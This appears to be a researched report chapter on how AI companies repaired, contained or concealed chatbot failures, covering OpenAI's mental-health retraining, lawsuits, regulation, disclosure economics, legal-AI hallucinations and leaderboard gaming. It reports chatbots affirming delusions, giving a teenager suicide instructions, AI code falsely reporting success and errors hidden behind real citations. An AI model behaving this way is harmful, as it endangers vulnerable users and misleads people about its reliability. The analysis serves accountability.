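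OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote guides to good and bad responses, checked them with clinicians, and used them to train and test the model. For example, if a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model should take his fear seriously, tell him that no aircraft can do this, and suggest people who could help.

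OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The last two groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

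OpenAI reported these improvements:

| Problem | Fall in bad responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in bad responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good responses on a hard automated test, August's GPT-5 → October's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

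The first column matters most in judging whether this was a repair, because it covers real conversations, including ones nobody complained about. But OpenAI published the reduction without the starting rate. If August's GPT-5 had responded badly to 10% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% cut would still leave 19,600 people getting bad responses each week. If it had responded badly to 40%, the cut would leave 78,400.

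OpenAI chose conversations for the automated test that were likely to produce bad responses, so the 27% doesn't mean that GPT-5 failed most distressed users in August. On this test, bad responses fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. Clinicians found that they fell by only 39%, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians rated different conversations, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI had trained the model towards the definitions used in the automated test, so the clinicians' figure is safer to rely on. That figure is still imprecise, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

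### What outside testers found

In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition instead of just recommending a hotline. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

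The same partners published a broader assessment in November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions and rated all four an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots had become much better at answering explicit statements about suicide. But they often missed signs of psychosis, mania or an eating disorder that a user revealed gradually, and their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. The labs had made the most progress on the failure that is easiest to recognise in a transcript and most likely to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

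In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab measured where GPT-5 was strong and weak. They started with 18 reported cases of harm and used GPT-5 to create 2,160 variations with users of different ages, genders and incomes. In each, the simulated user's distress deepened over three to five stages. A smaller version of GPT-5 then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

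GPT-5's replies helped 86.7% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% for Google's Gemma 3, the next best of the four models. GPT-5 did worst when users were becoming addicted to a chatbot (71.6%). It also helped less at the first stage of distress (76.4%) than at the fourth (93.0%), although an early reply might keep the crisis from developing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that this lab found GPT-5 significantly improved. In the published study, GPT-5 did better than three rivals, but the study didn't include its predecessor, GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 improved. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the users' messages and a related model graded the replies. The grader saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could easily miss the gradual failures that the Stanford psychiatrists had noticed.

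Improvements can also slip. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compares answers to the same prompts before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource:

| The response included | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
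| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On prompts about depression, the share of responses that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% between the two rounds. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in that time, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop. The reviewers also judged much of the advice clinically sound. But in one conversation, after the tester had described four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. OpenAI could learn very little about which answers are good from a preference given in that state.

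### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

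| Date | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users send Altman puzzling emails about their conversations with ChatGPT | Altman asks senior staff to look into them |
| June 2025 | The New York Times reports on users drawn into delusions | The head of safety systems presents work on vulnerable users to staff |
| 7 August 2025 | | Makes GPT-5 the default |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | Admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
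| September 2025 | Two state attorneys general write to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission demands information | Introduces parental controls |
| 3 October 2025 | | Releases the retrained GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides; The New York Times reports nearly 50 mental health crises | |
| February 2026 | | Retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues | |
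| 18 August 2026 | | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue | |

GPT-5 came out 19 days before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit can't have caused the model's improvements. By then, OpenAI staff had seen the emails, the newspaper reports, the MIT study of heavy users and the failed April update.

The October version is harder to judge. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was already working on an update that would help bring people in a delusional state back to reality. It also said it had planned to wait before publishing more about this work, but decided not to because of "recent heartbreaking cases". Publicity at least brought the announcement forward, and it may have sped up the engineering work too.

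Parental controls are the repair that legal pressure explains best. OpenAI promised them the day a teenager's parents sued the company, and introduced them the following month. In between, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They had unusual leverage because they were reviewing the company's plan to restructure its business.

Losing users explains very little about why companies made these repairs, since many of the people who were harmed kept using the products for hours every day. Ordinary users may not notice such repairs. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT safety summaries, which help it recognise a risk that builds up over time. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, testers had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so a lab that chose features only by user preference would have had no reason to build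 them.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that safety improvements of this kind come only after documented harm. Fear of lawsuits could explain that, but so could staff being shocked by what they had learned. The timing makes it fairly clear that lost users didn't drive the repairs. It doesn't show how much was due to courts and publicity and how much to OpenAI's own concern, though outside pressure probably made the company act faster and do more for teenagers.

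### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Others preferred GPT-4o for creative writing. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it again.

For the next six months, subscribers could choose a model that OpenAI's own clinicians rated as worse for people in distress. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) noted in October that older, less safe models were still available. OpenAI tried to limit the damage by sending sensitive conversations to a safer model, even when the user had chosen another one. This annoyed some subscribers who were paying for GPT-4o.

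OpenAI also offered users who missed GPT-4o's warmth a choice of personalities, such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them agree with false beliefs more often. A model can in principle sound friendly and still refuse to confirm a delusion, but OpenAI would need to run its distress tests separately for each personality to check that it does. The competitive pressure behind the October "code orange" gave the company a strong reason to offer the choice.

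OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among the paying subscribers who could choose it. If the 0.1% refers to all users, and 8.5% of them were paying, as OpenAI reported later in 2026, then roughly 1.2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day.

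Either way, keeping GPT-4o no longer helped OpenAI much commercially. Keeping it also carried a legal risk, since the November lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had rushed it to market despite internal warnings. The protest had delayed the retirement by six months, and OpenAI retired the model once few customers were likely to leave.

### Character.AI stops open-ended chats with minors

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, gave up more users for safety than OpenAI did. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had developed a close relationship with its chatbots, and she alleged that the company had failed to respond adequately when he talked about harming himself. More families sued, and the company added suicide-prevention features.

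About a year after Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI said users under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company, Google and Character.AI's two founders, both of whom now work at Google, agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy (2026), *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

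This is better evidence that legal pressure works than anything in OpenAI's record, because Character.AI was turning away users who wanted to stay, which ordinary commercial motives would have discouraged. But regulators and the press were also paying attention, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company. The settlement terms were not public when Duffy reported the settlements, so other companies couldn't learn from them how much such a failure costs.

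### How much of this was repair?

| Change | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining GPT-5 | Repair, but incomplete | By OpenAI's count, bad responses became rarer in ordinary conversations |
| Sending sensitive conversations to a safer model | Containment | The older models stayed as they were |
| Hotlines, break reminders and parental alerts | Containment | They limit the harm without changing how the model treats a delusion |
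| Retiring GPT-4o | Repair within ChatGPT | ChatGPT users no longer encounter that model's failures |
| Character.AI's limit on minors | Containment | Adults can still talk to the same chatbots |

Containment that depends on age works only if the company can tell who is a child. Common Sense Media tested this on ChatGPT with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, the testers talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its answers but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

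Nothing in the table clearly hid a failure, but parental alerts could do so if they don't work. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on each for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. A parent who assumes that no alert means no problem may check less often, which would make a crisis harder to notice but no less likely.

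### The law in December 2026

Some American states now regulate companion chatbots. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call California's Senate Bill 243 the first law of its kind in the country, although a similar New York law took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. The California law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts those used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties mostly require containment, so a company could meet them with a model that still confirms delusions, provided it handles talk of suicide properly.

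The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an order is a way to collect information and is not an accusation of breaking the law.

#### State lawsuits over safety claims

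The states went further on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), their main claim is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

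According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion in their complaints as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. They also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", pointing to dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. If that argument succeeds, consumer law could penalise everyday errors as well as tragedies.

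But a company can close the gap between its claims and its product by either improving the product or promising less. A small warning may not be enough, because courts and regulators usually consider the overall impression a company gives its customers. OpenAI's notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" might therefore not cancel out a prominent claim that it is safe for teenagers. The retailer whose assistant promises 30 days for refunds also can't count on small print to protect it.

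#### Private lawsuits

Individuals can sue without waiting for a state to act. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing OpenAI, announced three more cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group had already filed a dozen, and that a California court is handling many of them together.

OpenAI disputes these claims. It has asked a court to dismiss lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. In cases over a mass shooting in Canada, it argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. Press accounts from the autumn of 2026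 mention no verdict against the company. So far, the cases have put pressure on OpenAI through publicity, legal costs and the risk of losing, but they haven't established what a chatbot company owes its users.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Europe is making such claims easier to win. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI and cloud services, as a product. Someone who sues must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

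Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business can't use it to recover its own losses from a lab. They can claim for death or injury, which now includes medically recognised psychological harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. They can also claim for damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. Purely financial losses aren't covered, so the customer with the $300 coat would get nothing. The company can't exclude or cap this liability in its terms of use, which gives injured consumers a protection that most business customers lack.

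A chatbot already on sale before December stays under the old rules at first, but a substantial update can bring it under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Labs update their models often, so many chatbots could soon be covered. A company also can't escape liability for a later defect caused by its own update or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update. If a lab learns of a dangerous flaw after release, leaving the model alone could therefore cost more than fixing it.

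The directive may take effect unevenly, because each country has to write it into its own law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so a claimant in a country that is late may have to rely on the old law. Even under the new law, a family would have to persuade a court that the chatbot's answers caused the harm, rather than an existing illness or other troubles.

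## How are failures hidden in each market?

A family can sue over a harmful answer only if someone connects the answer to the harm. A lab can therefore avoid the consequences of a failure by hiding it, unless a rival exposes it. Economists have found conditions under which competition leaves a defect hidden, even though a rival with a better product would seem to gain by exposing it, and AI often meets those conditions.

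### Why silence should give a bad product away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose four vendors' assistants give wrong answers 2%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and each vendor can prove its rate at no cost. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average, 15.5%, so the best vendor publishes its 2%. Buyers now expect 20% from the other three, so the vendor at 10% publishes too. The vendor at 20% follows, because buyers would otherwise expect 25%. Only the worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, and buyers can infer from its silence that its rate is 30%.

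In Akerlof's market for lemons, by contrast, good sellers can't prove they are good. AI vendors are often closer to Akerlof's sellers because they don't meet the conditions for Grossman and Milgrom's argument. The argument requires a vendor to know its own error rate, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. It also requires buyers to be able to trust the published number, but if vendors choose the questions and mark the answers themselves, a poor vendor can claim a 2% error rate as easily as a good one.

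Quality also has to fit on a single scale. With dozens of benchmarks to choose from, a vendor can publish only the results it does well on and leave buyers to guess whether it ran the other tests. Publishing must also carry no penalty, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a lab that documents a weakness gives plaintiffs evidence against it.

Finally, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. Many never think about what the seller left out.

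### When hiding survives competition

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) examines what happens when some buyers overlook part of a product's cost. In one example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who haven't thought about extras such as parking and phone calls spend $20 on them, and the extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80.

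A rival could charge $100, include the extras for free and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who understands the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of parking. If the inconvenience is equivalent to another $10, the total is $90, which is still better than $100. The warning therefore helps the other hotel's guests avoid the charges without winning the rival any of them as customers, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

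The result depends on how many guests are unaware, because their spending pays for the cheap room:

| Share of guests who are unaware | Advertised room price | Total cost to an unaware guest | Total cost to an aware guest | Price at the honest rival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | $100 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | $100 |

In the last row, aware guests prefer the honest hotel, so hiding the charges no longer pays. The general condition for hiding to survive is:

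*α* > *e*/*p̄*

Here *α* is the share of unaware buyers, *e* is what it costs an aware buyer to avoid the hidden charge, and *p̄* is the most the seller can charge. In the example, hiding can survive if more than 10/20, or half, of the guests are unaware. Some markets easily exceed that share. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

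Buyers can learn from experience, which makes hiding harder. Suppose each guest faces the charges ten times. If unaware guests learn after eight, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. If they learn after two, it rises to 250%, which is impossible to meet. But AI users don't learn from wrong answers they never discover, and new users and features keep arriving.

Charges for failed attempts fit this model well. A business might choose an agent for its low advertised price and only later find out how much its retries cost, while a better-informed customer sets a spending limit.

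A wrong answer fits Gabaix and Laibson's model less well because the lab doesn't collect the money its customer loses, and only saves the cost of a repair. Gabaix and Laibson don't cover this case, but we can reason about it similarly. Suppose a repair would add $20 a month to an assistant's price, and unchecked errors cost each user $50. If an informed user can catch the errors with $10 worth of checking, the cheaper assistant is still the better deal, and a rival that advertises its repair wins no customers. If checking costs $30, informed users will pay for the repair.

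A rival would gain the most by exposing failures that take a lot of work to check, such as a missed legal case, but those are also the hardest to prove to a buyer.

### Accuracy claims in legal research

Vendors of legal research tools, for example, made unusually strong claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Both relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and then gives the results to a language model to write the answer.

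Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in the spring of 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't change the test to suit the results. They put the questions to three legal tools and to GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as supporting a statement.

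Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. The company's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but far more often than their vendors' advertising suggested.

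LexisNexis could still defend its wording, because it had promised only that the linked citations would be real. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case decided by another judge. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss the error, and reading the case to find it takes much longer. Replacing invented cases with real ones that don't support the answer therefore conceals the failure.

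These figures are now mostly out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and both companies have since launched new assistants. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found fewer hallucinations, but the vendors didn't publish their data, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The strongest objection to the study was that the products had changed, which will be true of almost any careful study by the time it comes out.

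Newer tests are more favourable to AI but leave out Lexis and Westlaw. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI tools, found that ChatGPT and three legal research tools from smaller vendors answered legal questions more accurately than lawyers did.

Their current error rates are therefore uncertain, though the subtler kind of error still occurs. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently in a version from after August 2025. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real legal authorities but included false quotations and misleading arguments. The court blamed the lawyer for failing to check them, which shows that professionals who rely on the tool bear the consequences of its errors. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

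### What contracts and paperwork keep private

Magesh and colleagues note that legal AI tools have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields, which makes them hard for outsiders to test. Business software has long had such restrictions, and some licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Lawyers call this ban a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose 1983 benchmark made Oracle's database look slow.

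A ban on publishing test results hurts buyers most when failures are rare. A business that checks 200 random outputs will probably miss an error that occurs once in every 1,000 tasks. If 50 businesses each do this, they should expect to find about ten errors in 10,000 outputs, but they can learn how common the error is only if they are allowed to compare results.

Confidential incident reports have a similar effect. If the vendor of the refund assistant discovers that an update made it misread returns policies, it may explain this to the retailer that complained and ask it to keep the explanation private. Forty other shops that use the same assistant then won't know to check their own answers. If the vendor repairs the assistant for everyone, the secrecy matters less, though the shops still won't know which past customers received wrong answers.

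Confidentiality can also make companies more honest, because they are more willing to describe a failure that won't appear in the press or in a lawsuit. California took this approach with Senate Bill 53. Since January 2026, the law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it exempts these reports from public-records requests. But it covers catastrophic dangers, such as loss of control over a model, rather than everyday wrong answers, so it does little to help a business choose between two assistants.

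Compliance documents can hide failures even when the vendor keeps nothing secret. A vendor may have a written AI policy, a register of risks and a committee that reviews complaints, and still sell an assistant that gives 500 wrong refund answers a month. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with buying a car. Buyers want to know that the factory followed good procedures, but also how the car performed in a crash test and on the road.

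They worry that companies will do no more than the minimum standard requires, because companies put their effort into passing the review and get no credit for better results. They are campaigning for a certificate based on results, so they have an interest in finding fault with the existing paperwork. Still, their distinction between paperwork and results is useful to buyers. Almost every vendor will say that it reviews its errors, so a procurement department will learn more by asking for the error rate on a random sample.

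Some failures are hidden inside the product, as when AI-written code reports success after an operation has failed. Asking another AI to look for such code may not help a business much. When Parris tried this, a language model reported only about one problem for every 44 that his rule-based scanner flagged. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, so the model didn't necessarily miss all the rest.

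### What consumers can't see

Failures stay hidden in the consumer market because consumers have trouble recognising a bad answer. They rarely sign a confidentiality clause, and nothing stops most of them from posting the bad answers they do notice online.

A general disclaimer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If every answer has a warning, a reader knows only that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. But if just 20 answers had a warning, and those included 8 of the 10 errors, an answer with a warning would have a 40% chance of being wrong and one without would have a 2.5% chance.

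A disclaimer under every answer may protect the lab, but users soon stop noticing it. Gabaix and Laibson had similar doubts about requiring banks to print their fees in larger type.

People who are unsure tend to hesitate or qualify what they say, and listeners use this to decide how far to trust them. If a lab trains an assistant to sound equally sure of everything, perhaps because users rate such answers highly, users lose this clue and its errors become harder to spot.

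Unannounced changes make it harder to establish that a failure exists. A business can compare a dated snapshot of a model with the new version, but when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT users who felt that the answers had become worse had no earlier version to compare them with. A screenshot from last month might show a failure that no longer existed. Labs also deliver many repairs without announcing them, so an unannounced change isn't evidence of bad intentions, but users have to take the lab's word for whether the model improved.

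### The Leaderboard Illusion

Consumers who can't judge an assistant may look at a ranking instead. The best known comes from Arena (formerly LM Arena), where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some labs had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. Before releasing Llama 4 in spring 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, or 43 counting those on a separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10. The paper's conference version notes that Meta then published one model, which took second place.

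Choosing the best of many scores can raise a ranking in two ways. First, each score has a margin of error, so if a lab enters 27 identical models, the top score will be higher than the true one by luck alone. With a standard error of 10 points, it would be about 20 points too high on average. Second, if the versions really differ, the lab learns which one Arena's voters like most.

Singh and colleagues tested both on the live site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. But the margins of error were about 20 points or more in each direction and overlapped, so we can't tell from the study how much of the 38-point gap was real.

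Arena replied that the effect is much smaller than the paper claimed. The paper's abstract simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but that number depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It is also hard to reconcile with the gain of about 50 points for 20 versions that the paper gives elsewhere. Arena calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead should win 51.6% of its matches, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

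An outside estimate falls between the two. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used AI judges on Arena matches to estimate that reporting only the best of 27 versions could add 32 to 56 points, depending on how the judging was set up. Human voters may behave differently, so the estimate doesn't settle the argument.

Arena is right that luck fades with fresh votes, but a lab keeps the advantage of having found the version that voters like most. Arena sees nothing wrong with that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. However, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce factual correctness, honesty or safety. A lab that picks the winner of 27 trials may therefore pick the version that hides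 its errors best.

The release of Llama 4 suggests that this concern is justified. Meta let people download a different version from the one that ranked second. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below rival models that were already months old.

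Several of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models to voters too rarely. Arena pointed out that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models there in 2025. But Willison argues that Arena's reply skipped the most interesting point, that outsiders don't see the lower scores.

The researchers made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted only some of them. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April 2026:

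| What the researchers asked for | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted; Arena gives the results to the lab privately, and the lab can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted; the only limit is what Arena's system can handle |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
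| Show models to voters more fairly | Partly adopted; the chances are typically equal, but Arena can show new or leading models more often |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which corrects for lucky scores in private testing. A lab that previews a model on Arena before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent another case like Llama 4's. But labs can still choose the version that voters like most and keep the other scores secret.

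According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in the autumn of 2026 Arena began counting how often commands fail when it scores agents that use a computer's command line. A failed command is easier to verify than a good answer, so a lab can't improve this score only by making its agent more likeable.

### Did publicity speed up software patches?

Software companies had similar reasons to keep security flaws quiet. In the early 2000s, someone who found a flaw could report it privately to the vendor, which might take months to fix it. Publishing the flaw instead put pressure on the vendor but also helped attackers. As a compromise, CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gave vendors 45 days before publishing a flaw, whether or not they had released a patch.

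In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues used data from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to study how long vendors took to patch flaws. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor that would otherwise have a 1% chance of releasing the patch each day, that would cut the median wait from about 69 days to about 27. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

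*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Chris Forman and colleagues, 2010) examines how competition affects patching, using flaws that several vendors shared. Vendors patched faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also patched faster when companies in other markets had it, probably because any of those companies could reveal the flaw to everyone by releasing its own patch.

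Neither study was an experiment, so flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay secret, such as by being easier to find and fix. Still, the results suggest that publicity and competition can lead to repairs if everyone can see who has the flaw.

Some AI failures closely resemble security flaws. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning had a specific cause that Anthropic could remove. A trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules is also easy to reproduce, and publishing it helps attackers, so a disclosure deadline like CERT's makes sense.

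Hallucination and sycophancy are harder to patch than security flaws. Researchers can check a security fix by running the old attack again and looking for the changed code. But when a newspaper publishes a chatbot's wrong answer, the lab can train the model to answer that question correctly without reducing its error rate on similar questions. In general, training against a detectable sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign without changing the behaviour.

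The vendor also may not be able to fix the failure. In the software studies, each vendor could write its own patch for a shared flaw. Vendors that build on the same AI model share its failures too, but most of them can only add filters and rules around the model. They have to wait for the lab to change the model itself, and the lab may feel less pressure to do so because the public complaints are about the vendor's product.
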